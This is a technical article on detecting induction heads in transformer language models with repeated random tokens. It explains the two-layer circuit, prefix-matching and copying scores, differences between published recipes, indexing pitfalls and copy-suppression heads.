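# Detecting induction heads in transformers with repeated random tokens

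## What an induction head is and why random tokens reveal it

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head pushes the model's prediction towards "Dursley". This is usually written [A][B]...[A] → [B], meaning that B followed A earlier, A has just appeared again, and B is now a likelier continuation. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named these heads in 2021. Induction heads attract interest largely because of their link with in-context learning, in which a model uses material in its input to predict better, without any change to its weights. Copying what came next last time is about the simplest form of such learning.

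The standard way to find induction heads takes little compute. A researcher gives the model an input that contains the same random sequence of tokens two or more times in a row, then checks which heads, once the repetition begins, attend from each token to the one that followed its previous occurrence.

### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may split into several. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score for that token coming next. A final step converts the logits into probabilities.

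Each position in the model has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the vector can carry several pieces of information at once. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

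A standard layer consists of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately, and a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head has two sets of weights that do different jobs.

The QK ("query-key") circuit determines where the head attends. It maps the residual stream at the current position i to a query vector qᵢ, and the residual stream at each position j ≤ i to a key vector kⱼ. The attention score is the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A softmax converts the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights form row i of the attention pattern, a matrix with one row per query position and one column per key position.

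The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head writes. It sums the vectors at the attended positions, weighted by attention, then transforms the sum and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. Two heads with identical attention patterns could still affect the prediction quite differently if their OV circuits differ.

### How the induction circuit works

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, which were small enough to analyse in detail. In a two-layer model, they found second-layer heads that completed repeated sequences by using the output of a first-layer head.

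For example, the name "Dursleys" splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When the text has just reached "urs" for the second time, "urs" is A and "leys" is B.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one immediately before it. At the first "leys" it attends to "urs" and adds a record to the residual stream there: the token before this position was "urs".
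2. In the second layer, at the second "urs", the induction head forms its query from the current token.
3. The induction head forms its keys from the records that the previous-token head left behind. The key at "leys" encodes "urs", so it matches the query, and most of the attention goes to "leys".
4. The OV circuit copies the identity of the attended token forward and raises the logit of "leys".

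In the third step, the keys carry information shifted by one position, so the match lands on the token after the earlier "urs", which is the token to copy. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, meaning that one head's output is used to compute another head's keys. A head that matched "urs" directly against "urs" would attend to the earlier "urs" itself, which doesn't help predict what follows. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that the attended token's own identity is nearly irrelevant to where the head attends but essential to what it outputs. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

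The small model's weights are consistent with this account. If the circuit works as described, the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head should favour matches between identical tokens, and the OV circuit should make tokens raise their own logits. Both properties tend to produce positive eigenvalues in the relevant matrices, and all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had selected these heads for their large K-composition. They answered that a large composition term need not be positive, and that the selection did not favour positive OV circuits.

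They also presented the two-head arrangement as only the minimal way to build an induction head. A 2023 correction supports this. A software bug had hidden some of the composition in their main example, and the corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a comment published with the Olsson paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, roughly estimated how much the simple description leaves out. He replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head the replacement recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact [A][B]...[A] matches and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%. Allowing for two-token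 matches such as [A][B][C]...[A][B] added another 10%, which left roughly a quarter unexplained even in these small models.

### Why a single layer is not enough

An attention score depends on two vectors, one at the current position and one at the position it is compared with. In the first layer, the vector at "leys" encodes "leys" but nothing about its neighbours, so its score with a later "urs" is the same whether the earlier text read "urs leys" or "cat leys". The score can also depend on position, but a token's position doesn't reveal which token precedes it. For the score to depend on the preceding token, a head in an earlier layer must first write that token's identity into the vector, which takes two layers.

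Attention heads in one-layer models do something cruder. Elhage and colleagues show that these heads amount to tables of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current token together adjust the odds of the next one. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be mainly copying: they attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raised those tokens' logits. Some of this copying looks very much like induction. For example, the name "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, and certain one-layer heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and then predict "alph". But this depends on having learned how that particular name splits, whereas an induction head needs no such fact about A or B.

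Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit that holds however a single layer combines its heads. For one layer to solve the task, the number of heads times the vector dimension times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the input length. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length, provided the vocabulary has no more tokens than the input.

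The proof goes roughly like this. Alice has a string of k arbitrary bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build a sequence with her bits in every second position. Bob puts a "?" just before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another "?" at the end. A model that performs induction must output the wanted bit at that last position. In a single attention layer, Alice's tokens affect the last position only through one weighted average and one normalising total per head. She could send Bob those numbers and let him finish the calculation. No message shorter than k bits can work for every string and every choice of position, so the numbers must contain at least k bits in total, and the model must be large enough to hold them. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which explains how to construct transformers by hand for particular tasks, cites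 the theorem as the reason its induction construction has several layers.

The theorem describes how model size must grow with context length. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, vectors of dimension 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the product of heads, dimension and precision is about 147,000, far above the context length, so the theorem alone does not rule out a one-layer model of that size solving the task in some roundabout way. In practice, their one-layer model never formed induction heads.

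Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each head's key at a position could mix in the key from the previous position, in a proportion set by a trainable parameter. This "smeared key" gives a single head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, which suggests that the improvement depends on this information.

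### One name, two definitions

So far "induction head" has referred to a mechanism, as it did when Elhage and colleagues introduced the term. They described a head that copies what followed an earlier match, and explained how its weights make it do so. Less than three months later, largely the same group conceded that they had been vague about the exact definition. They had used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that they had found tended to occur together.

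Olsson and colleagues replaced this with a definition by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence of tokens, an induction head shows two properties:

- prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (or of the last few tokens); and
- copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Real heads show both properties to varying degrees, some well above chance. The definition does not include a previous-token head or any other cause of the behaviour.

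Olsson and colleagues made this change because they wanted to study models of up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, where they had no workable way of identifying an induction head from the weights. In an attention-only model, researchers can multiply the weight matrices along each path from input tokens to logits and inspect the product. The non-linear function in an MLP prevents this, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The number of possible paths also grows quickly with depth. Running the model and recording its attention works at any size.

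In small attention-only models, the behavioural measurements were checked against the weights. The copying measurement correlated well with the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, and the prefix-matching measurement with the QK term that runs through previous-token heads. This is good reason to trust the measurements as a sign of the induction circuit in those models, but relying on them in a large model with MLPs is an extrapolation.

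The extrapolation can fail in a known way. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that adds information about position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies back its position. The induction head then adds one to that position and attends to the token there, B. This "pointer arithmetic" works through the query instead of the key and needs no previous-token head. On repeated random tokens, the induction head attends to the same place as in the two-head circuit.

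Induction heads can also match on more than one token, which the minimal circuit cannot do. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads use the tokens before the earlier match to attend to the successors that predict what comes next.

A head can pass the behavioural test without implementing the two-head circuit, though any head that implements the circuit will pass. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay that grew out of interpretability work at Redwood Research, says people routinely conflate the two definitions. They explain the two-head circuit, then cite evidence that induction heads matter in large models, as though researchers had found that circuit there. The essay argues that the circuit is an incomplete description of even a two-layer model, so it is over-optimistic to infer how a head in layer 28 of a ten-billion-parameter model works from its attention on random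 tokens. Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* first identified heads in a two-layer model by where they attended, then separately tested explanations of how they worked. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, uses "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for any head that shows the behaviour.

### Why the tokens are random

Ordinary text often repeats itself, but a head can attend to the right token for many reasons other than induction. Suppose a head attends from the second "Mrs" in a story to the earlier "Dursley". An induction head would do this because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" before. A plain copying head, of the kind found even in one-layer models, could produce the same attention pattern because it attends from "Mrs" to any earlier surname, since surnames often follow "Mrs".

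Random tokens distinguish these two explanations. If every token in the sequence is drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary, nothing the model has learned about language helps it predict the next one. During the first copy, with a vocabulary of 50,000, even the best possible guess is right once in 50,000 times. From the second copy onwards, the next token is almost completely determined, but only by earlier tokens in the same input. A copying head that relies on plausible word pairs will scatter its attention over the sequence, since any plausible pairs occur only by accident. A head that consistently attends to the correct position must be using the repetition. Olsson and colleagues give this as their reason for including random sequences in the definition of an induction head.

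Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on a random sequence repeated three times. They called this probably the hardest test available for these heads, because such input looks nothing like the training data. The heads passed, which is strong evidence that they use a general rule rather than a memorised table of word pairs, though the test doesn't show what else they do on ordinary text.

The grid below shows the attention pattern of an idealised induction head. The input is a start token, then four random tokens, then the same four tokens again. Rows are query positions, columns are key positions, and a dot marks where most of the attention goes.

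| | start | lamp | ochre | seven | drift | lamp | ochre | seven | drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | ● | | | | | | | | |
| **lamp** | ● | | | | | | | | |
| **ochre** | ● | | | | | | | | |
| **seven** | ● | | | | | | | | |
| **drift** | ● | | | | | | | | |
| **lamp** | | | ● | | | | | | |
| **ochre** | | | | ● | | | | | |
| **seven** | | | | | ● | | | | |
| **drift** | | | | | | ● | | | |

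During the first copy, the head has nothing to match and attends to the start token. Once the second copy begins, its attention forms a diagonal stripe. The second "lamp" attends to "ochre", the second "ochre" to "seven", and so on, each three places back. For a random sequence of length L, the stripe lies L − 1 places behind the query. In a third copy, each token has two earlier occurrences, so attention can also fall on a second stripe, 2L − 1 places back.

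These plots are easy to misread by one position. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token produces a stripe L places back, directly beside the induction stripe. A previous-token head produces a stripe one place back, just below the main diagonal. This stripe also runs through the first copy, because the head does not depend on repetition. The prefix-matching score is the average attention along the induction stripe.

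## Building the test sequence and computing the prefix-matching score

The same few runs of a model yield the prefix-matching score for every attention head in it. The procedure has six steps.

1. Draw N tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Append an exact copy of those N tokens.
3. Put the model's start-of-sequence token in front. Its usual abbreviation is BOS, for "beginning of sequence".
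4. Run the model on the resulting 2N + 1 tokens and record every head's attention pattern.
5. For each head, average the weights along the induction stripe, using only queries in the second copy.
6. Repeat with newly drawn tokens and average the results.

In the fourth step, the tokens should enter the model as token IDs, not as text. If they are converted to text first, the tokenizer may merge neighbouring fragments into longer tokens, and the copies will then no longer have length N. Many fast implementations of attention don't store the attention pattern, so the researcher has to switch the model to a slower implementation that does.

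### The formula on a small example

Number the positions from 0, so that BOS is at 0, the first copy runs from 1 to N and the second from N + 1 to 2N. Let a(t, j) be the weight that the query at position t gives to the key at position j. The score is

PM = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(t, t − N + 1), summed from t = N + 1 to t = 2N − 1.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) use this formula in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* to find induction heads in the language models inside speech recognisers. The key position t − N + 1 is N − 1 places behind the query, where the induction stripe appears.

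In this example, N = 4 and the input is BOS A B C D A B C D. The table shows invented attention weights for one head. Each row is a query in the second copy, and its weights sum to 1. The bold weights count towards the score.

| Query | BOS (0) | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | D (4) | A (5) | B (6) | C (7) | D (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5) | 0.10 | 0.04 | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | | | |
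| B (6) | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | | |
| C (7) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | **0.90** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| D (8) | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80.

The sum leaves out the last row because the input ends at the second D, so there is no next token for the head to help predict. The row still has a valid induction target, the second A at position 5, which follows the first D at position 4. This head puts 0.60 of its attention there. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) keeps the last row and divides by N instead of N − 1, which gives (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.75 in this example. The choice can change a score by at most 1/N, which is 0.25 here but 0.02 at N = 50.

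### The diagonal next door

Duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier copy of the current token, so their attention appears in the stripe next to the bold weights, at a(t, t − N). In the example, the weights in that stripe are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, which average 0.04, so this head is not a duplicate-token head.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured the induction and duplicate-token stripes in GPT-2 small while studying how the model works out who receives something in a sentence. They drew 100 tokens, repeated the sequence once, and averaged attention weights over the second half. The induction score was the average weight 99 places back, and the duplicate-token score was the average weight 100 places back. From the same runs, they also averaged the weight one place back to find previous-token heads.

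A duplicate-token head only has to match the current token to an identical one, so it can be in the first layer, unlike an ordinary induction head. One of the duplicate-token heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small is in the first layer. If a scan for induction heads ranks first-layer heads highest, the most likely explanation is that the code read the wrong diagonal.

### Which tokens to draw

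Olsson and colleagues excluded the most common and least common tokens from the draw. They don't give a reason, but two are plausible. A very rare token may have appeared so seldom in training that the model never learned a useful vector for it, so a head's failure to match it would be poor evidence about the head. Very common tokens, such as a comma or "the", recur often in ordinary text and are followed by many different tokens, so a head may have learned to treat them differently from a name.

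Special tokens, such as the markers for the start or end of a text, are a clearer problem. The model may treat one in the middle of a random sequence as a boundary between two texts, and heads may attend to it as they would to the real start token. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by drawing tokens only from the middle of the vocabulary when it used the score to check whether the heads that carry a user's opinion were just ordinary induction heads. Many vocabularies number their tokens roughly from common to rare, so a slice from the middle also drops most of the tokens that Olsson and colleagues excluded.

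Others, including Wang and colleagues and Fedorchenko and Alumäe, drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, special markers included. This makes almost no difference for GPT-2, which has one special marker among its 50,257 tokens, so a draw of 100 tokens includes it about once in 500 times. Some newer chat models reserve hundreds of these markers, and excluding them is then worth an extra line of code.

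The draw can also pick the same token twice. Suppose "lamp" appears twice in the first copy, once before "ochre" and once before "drift". At "lamp" in the second copy, an induction head may reasonably split its attention between "ochre" and "drift", but the formula counts only the attention to one of them.

For N draws from a vocabulary of V tokens, the expected number of matching pairs is N(N − 1) / (2V). With GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about 0.02 pairs at N = 50 and about 10 pairs at N = 1,000. Ten pairs would lower an otherwise perfect head's score by only about 1%. In a toy model with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a draw of 50 would contain about 12 pairs, and a perfect head that split its attention evenly would lose roughly a quarter of its score. These figures are calculated rather than measured. Drawing without replacement removes the problem at any length because no token can be drawn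 twice.

### How long to make the sequence

The input has to fit in the model's context, the longest input it can take. Aoyama and colleagues use N = 50, the value in TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting transformers. For models with a context shorter than 100 tokens, they cut N to half the context. Two copies then fill the context, leaving no room for a start token.

Very short sequences cause a worse problem. The smallest context that Aoyama and colleagues trained with was 4 tokens, which gives N = 2 and an input of the form A B A B. The induction target is N − 1 places back, which here is the previous token, so a previous-token head would get a perfect score. Uniform attention over all available positions would score about 0.29. At such lengths, a score means little unless we know what level of attention counts as random, which Aoyama and colleagues determine separately.

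Short sequences also lower the scores of heads that match on several tokens. At the first query of the second copy, only one token of the repetition has appeared, so a head that needs three matching tokens in a row will miss the first two targets. With two copies, that is 2 of 24 entries at N = 25 but 2 of 49 at N = 50.

At the other extreme, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models recall lists in order, used 1,000 common tokens repeated twice. A longer sequence is a harder test because the target is further away and there are more other positions to attend to. The softmax alone can lower the score considerably as these positions increase. Suppose a head gives the correct token 1,000 times the weight of any other single token, and all the other positions have equal weight. Halfway through the second copy at N = 50, the query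 has about 75 other positions to attend to, so the correct one gets 1,000 / 1,075, or 0.93, of the attention. At N = 1,000 there are about 1,500 others, and it gets 1,000 / 2,500, or 0.40. The head's score falls by more than half even though its preference for the correct token is the same.

Recording attention patterns for long sequences also takes a lot of memory. Llama-3.1-8B, whose instruction-tuned version both Bajaj and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied, has 1,024 heads. At N = 50, their attention patterns contain about 10 million numbers per sequence. At N = 1,000, they contain about 4 billion, which take up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The score uses only one diagonal of each head's pattern, so a program can save those diagonals at each layer and discard the rest.

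If the test uses only N = 50, a head that always attends 49 places back would get a perfect score without matching any tokens. This is unlikely in a real model, but running the test at two values of N rules it out, because the correct distance changes with N.

### How many sequences to average over

A single random sequence can contain tokens that happen to raise or lower a particular head's score, so most recipes average over several sequences. Olsson and colleagues used 10, Chen and colleagues used 30, and Fedorchenko and Alumäe used 40.

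These numbers differ less than they appear to. Forty sequences with 49 counted queries each provide 1,960 attention weights per head. The ten sequences of Olsson and colleagues each have four copies, which gives 750 queries and, if every match counts separately, 1,500 weights. A single sequence at N = 1,000 provides 999. But weights from the same sequence are not independent, because they share tokens and context. Several independently drawn sequences are therefore more informative than one long one, and they also show how much a head's score varies between draws. That variation matters mainly for heads near the cut-off the researcher later applies.

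For comparing heads or training checkpoints, it makes sense to draw the sequences once and reuse them, so that any difference in score comes from the model and not from the random tokens drawn.

### Why the start token matters

Olsson and colleagues put a start token before the sequence in their prefix-matching test but forgot it in their separate test of whether heads copy. They mention the mistake in a footnote and add that, without the start token, some heads that did prefix matching on real data got anomalously low scores on the test sequences.

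They give no figures and don't explain the effect. One possible explanation, unrelated to induction, is that the model was trained on texts that begin with a start token, so an input without one is unlike its training data. An induction head also attends to the start token when it has nothing to match. Without a start token, that attention has to go to other tokens, which in this test are the ones the head is supposed to match.

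The footnote describes only real induction heads scoring too low. Without a start token, a high score is therefore still good evidence that a head matches prefixes, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Wang and colleagues don't mention a start token in their method, and they still found high scores for the heads they expected.

It is best to start the test sequence the way the model's training sequences started. If a model family has no start-of-sequence token, a researcher can run the test with and without the marker that separated texts in training, and report both results. Adding a start token moves the query and the key by one position each, so the formula's offset stays the same. The second copy also begins one position later, so the rows to average shift by one.

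### What counts as a low or a high score

We can interpret a head's score by comparing it with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a head that attends uniformly. The query at position t can attend to t + 1 positions, including BOS and itself, so each gets a weight of 1 / (t + 1). At N = 50, the counted queries run from t = 51 to t = 99, so the weights fall from 1/52 to 1/100 and average about 0.014. For other lengths, the average is approximately 0.69 / N. Chen and colleagues give the score's null value as zero, which is close enough when the heads of interest score 0.5, but the difference is considerable at small N. A head can also score below the uniform value, for example by attending only to BOS.

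With two copies, the ceiling is 1. Each counted query has one correct position, and a perfect head gives it all its attention.

Using more than two copies can lower the maximum score. Olsson and colleagues used a 25-token sequence that appeared four times, and described the score as the average of all the matching entries in the attention pattern. Under this average, a query has one matching entry in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, but a head's attention weights at each query sum to only 1. For each token in the sequence, a perfect head therefore spreads a total weight of 3 over 6 entries, which averages 0.5. With R copies, the total weight is R − 1 and the number of entries is R(R − 1) / 2, so the maximum score is 2/R. This is 1 for two copies, 0.67 for three and 0.5 for four.

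This ceiling is also calculated, and it assumes that "average of all entries" is meant literally. If the code instead summed the matching weights at each query and then averaged over queries, the ceiling would be 1 for any number of copies. A third option is to read only the nearest stripe, N − 1 places back. A head that always attends to the most recent match would then score 1. A head that divides its attention equally among all the matches would average only 0.61, even though all of its attention is on correct tokens, because it would score 1 in the second copy, 0.5 in the third and 0.33 in the fourth. Using two copies avoids the ambiguity, and all the later recipes below do this.

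A dash in the table means the paper's description of its recipe gives no figure or doesn't mention the item. The values in the last two columns are calculated.

| Recipe | N | Copies | Start token | Tokens drawn from | Sequences | Uniform attention | Perfect head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | yes | vocabulary without commonest and rarest | 10 | 0.015 | 0.5 if all matching entries count separately |
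| Wang and colleagues | 100 | 2 | – | whole vocabulary | – | 0.007 | 1 |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 50, or half of a shorter context | 2 | – | – | – | 0.014 at N = 50 | 1 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | – | commonly used tokens | – | 0.0007 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 | 2 | yes | middle of vocabulary | 30 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | 50 | 2 | yes | whole vocabulary | 40 | 0.014 | 1 |

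Scores from different recipes are therefore not comparable, and a score reported without its recipe is hard to interpret. A score of 0.45 could come from a nearly perfect head in a four-copy test, or from a head that gives less than half its attention to the right token in a two-copy test. Rescaling by the ceiling would correct for the number of copies but not for sequence length, token choice or a missing start token, whose effects differ from head to head. Rankings of heads within one model should carry over between recipes better than the raw scores, though a head that works only over short distances could drop a long way at N = 1,000.

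Bajaj and colleagues report mean induction scores between 0.26 and 0.54 for eight models, at a length where uniform attention would score 0.0007. They also say that most heads in a model have similar scores. If so, a typical head gives a quarter to a half of its attention to one position out of as many as 2,000. That is hard to believe, because every previous-token head and every head that attends mostly to the first token should score near zero. The published numbers may be on a different scale from the formula, or may cover only some of the heads. Either way, they are not a suitable baseline for scores from another program.

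### The off-by-one error in the definition

In the sequence X A B ... A, where the second A is the current token, an induction head attends to B. Olsson and colleagues write in their definition that the head attends to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens", but the earlier token that was followed by A is X. A test built from that wording may therefore measure the wrong position. The next sentence of their definition correctly describes the head as attending to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which is B.

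The wording comes from a September 2022 correction. According to the paper's change log, the definition originally referred to tokens "preceded by the current token" in two places, which the authors replaced as incorrect. The original wording was right, since B is preceded by A, and the correction reversed it. The instructions for computing the score have the same problem, because they call for the attention to tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which again means X. Elsewhere, the paper describes an induction head as attending to previous instances of the current token, which would be A. Read literally, the passages point to three neighbouring positions.

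In small attention-only models, the score correlates with a measure computed from the weights, so very likely only the wording is wrong. Heads that rank high on the weight-based measure match the current token against information written by a previous-token head, which stores information about A at B's position. If the program had measured attention to X, these heads would have scored close to zero and the correlation would make no sense.

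Later papers also agree on B. Fedorchenko and Alumäe write the key position as t − N + 1, as do Bajaj and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues write the same position as i − (|x| − 1), where |x| is the length of the sequence. Wang and colleagues use an offset of 99, which is N − 1 for their 100 tokens. Chen and colleagues give no formula but describe the target as the token that followed the current token in the first copy.

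The three positions are easiest to keep apart by index:

| Key position | Token in X A B ... A | What a high average means |
|---|---|---|
| t − N − 1 | X | the literal reading of the corrected definition; not induction |
| t − N | A | duplicate-token head |
| t − N + 1 | B | prefix matching |

In the worked example, the literal reading would average the weights 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, giving a score of 0.04 instead of 0.80. The 0.10 appears only because the token before the first A is BOS.

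The simplest way to catch the indexing error before it affects any results is to check the input tokens. For every counted query position t, the token at t − N + 1 must be identical to the token at t + 1, because both are the next token of the repeated sequence. If they differ, the index is wrong. A wrong index can still pass by chance if the sequence contains duplicate tokens, which is another reason to draw without replacement.

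Testing the averaging code on a hand-built attention pattern also helps. If the pattern has a weight of 1 at each induction target, the code should return 1 for the induction diagonal and 0 for both of its neighbours. The test also catches the related mistake of averaging the whole diagonal, which most numerical libraries have a function to extract. The whole diagonal N − 1 places below the main one contains N + 2 entries, two of which belong to queries in the first copy, and one of those two is a weight on BOS. With this mistake, a head that always attends to BOS would score 1/52, or about 0.02, at N = 50, when it should score exactly 0. Selecting the rows of the second copy before averaging fixes this.

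Finally, a new implementation can be checked against published results for GPT-2 small. Counting layers and heads from zero, Wang and colleagues found head 5 of layer 5 and head 9 of layer 6 among the five highest induction scores, and head 1 of layer 0 and head 0 of layer 3 among the three highest duplicate-token scores. If the implementation ranks those two duplicate-token heads highest for induction, it is reading attention one position too early.

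## Checking that a head copies, and choosing a cut-off

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not what it writes. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the right token may raise that token's logit, leave it alone or lower it. The definition Olsson and colleagues use also requires the head to raise the logit, so a scan needs a second measurement.

A head can attend like an induction head without its output predicting the next word. This happens in GPT-2 small when the model has to predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues found that at the second "John", induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", and later heads use their output as a signal that "John" is a repeated name.

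Some researchers don't measure copying. Fedorchenko and Alumäe rank heads by prefix matching alone, and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this practice by citing a 2023 result from Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads from a model, lowest copying scores first. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the start, which suggests that nearly every head copies a little. If so, a copying score would do little to distinguish induction heads from other heads.

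This is a good argument against using the copying score alone. Olsson and colleagues also say that transformers contain many copying heads, of which induction heads are a subset. But not every head with the right attention pattern copies, and some do the opposite. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, gives some direct evidence that the output matters. Its method did worse when it used prefix matching alone instead of a probe of the whole head.

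### The copying score, step by step

Olsson and colleagues measure copying separately from prefix matching, on a different input.

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common. The sequence appears only once.
2. Run the model and record the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at each position.
3. Multiply that vector by the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into logits. This gives the head's direct effect on every logit, ignoring anything later layers do with its output.
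4. Subtract the mean effect, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
5. Set all negative values to zero (an operation called a ReLU), which keeps only the logits that the head raises.
6. Divide the rise in the attended token's logit by the rise for all tokens in the sample.
7. Rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, and average over 10 sequences.

Olsson and colleagues say the ratio in the sixth step runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one. The attended token's share of the total would reach 1 in the second case. The stated range makes sense if the denominator counts the attended token twice, once by itself and once in the total.

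Suppose a head attends to "ochre" and, after the fifth step, raises "ochre" by 3.0 and two other tokens by 0.5 each. These increases total 4.0, so the ratio is 3.0 / (3.0 + 4.0), or 0.43. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1 gives a copying score of 0.71.

On this reading, a head whose output is unrelated to the attended token would score about −0.85 rather than zero, because it would give that token about 1/25 of the total rise. A negative score could come from such a head or from one that suppresses the attended token. The ReLU also treats small and large drops in a logit the same. When reimplementing the score, it is worth running it on an untrained model first to see what heads with unrelated output score.

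Olsson and colleagues give both scores for three heads in their 40-layer model. All three meet their definition of an induction head, although two also do something more elaborate than literal copying.

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

On the reading above, the translation head's score of 0.20 means 43% of the total rise goes to the attended token. That is about ten times the indifferent level, though the score looks weak. Olsson and colleagues guess that the head's direct effect is imprecise because later layers process its output further. A strict cut-off on copying would exclude this head.

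### Measuring the logit on the repeated sequence

Chen and colleagues measure copying on the same repeated random tokens that they use for prefix matching. At each position in the second copy, they project the vector the head writes onto the unembedding vector of the correct next token, which gives the head's direct contribution to that token's logit. They then compare this with the head's contributions to 512 random vocabulary tokens that do not appear in the sequence, and express the difference in standard deviations (a z-score). Zero means no preference for the correct token, and a negative value means the head lowers that token's logit relative to the others.

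The two methods can disagree. A head whose OV circuit copies perfectly but which attends to the wrong places will do well on Olsson and colleagues' test and score near zero on direct contribution. Researchers usually want to know whether the head helps the model continue the repetition, and the direct contribution measures this more closely. But it is less independent of the prefix-matching score, since a head can hardly write the right token without attending to it. A z-score also removes the scale of the output, so a head that writes almost nothing can still score high, and the raw contribution is therefore worth reporting too.

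Aoyama and colleagues compared prefix matching with direct logit contribution in models trained on data with different amounts of repetition. The two measures agreed on which settings produced induction heads, but not on how strong the heads were. When repetition was most frequent and reliable, prefix-matching scores were very high, but the best head's logit contribution was only moderate, and weaker than in some settings with less repetition. Either measure would be enough to decide whether a model has induction heads, but not to compare their strength.

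Neither copying measure detects a head whose effect on the output passes through later layers. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) avoids this by intervening on each head and measuring the effect on the probability of the next random token.

### Heads that match the prefix and lower the token

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among the paper's unexplained curiosities.

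McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, offer an explanation based on head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. This model has only 12 layers, so such heads are not confined to deep models. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the head pushed against the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. McDougall and colleagues describe its main role in three steps:

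1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already appears in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

A suppressing head can get a high prefix-matching score even though it doesn't match prefixes. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, whereas a suppressing head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict. On repeated random tokens, both heads attend to the same position. At the second A in the sequence A B ... A, induction heads in earlier layers predict B, and the suppressing head attends to the earlier B because of that prediction.

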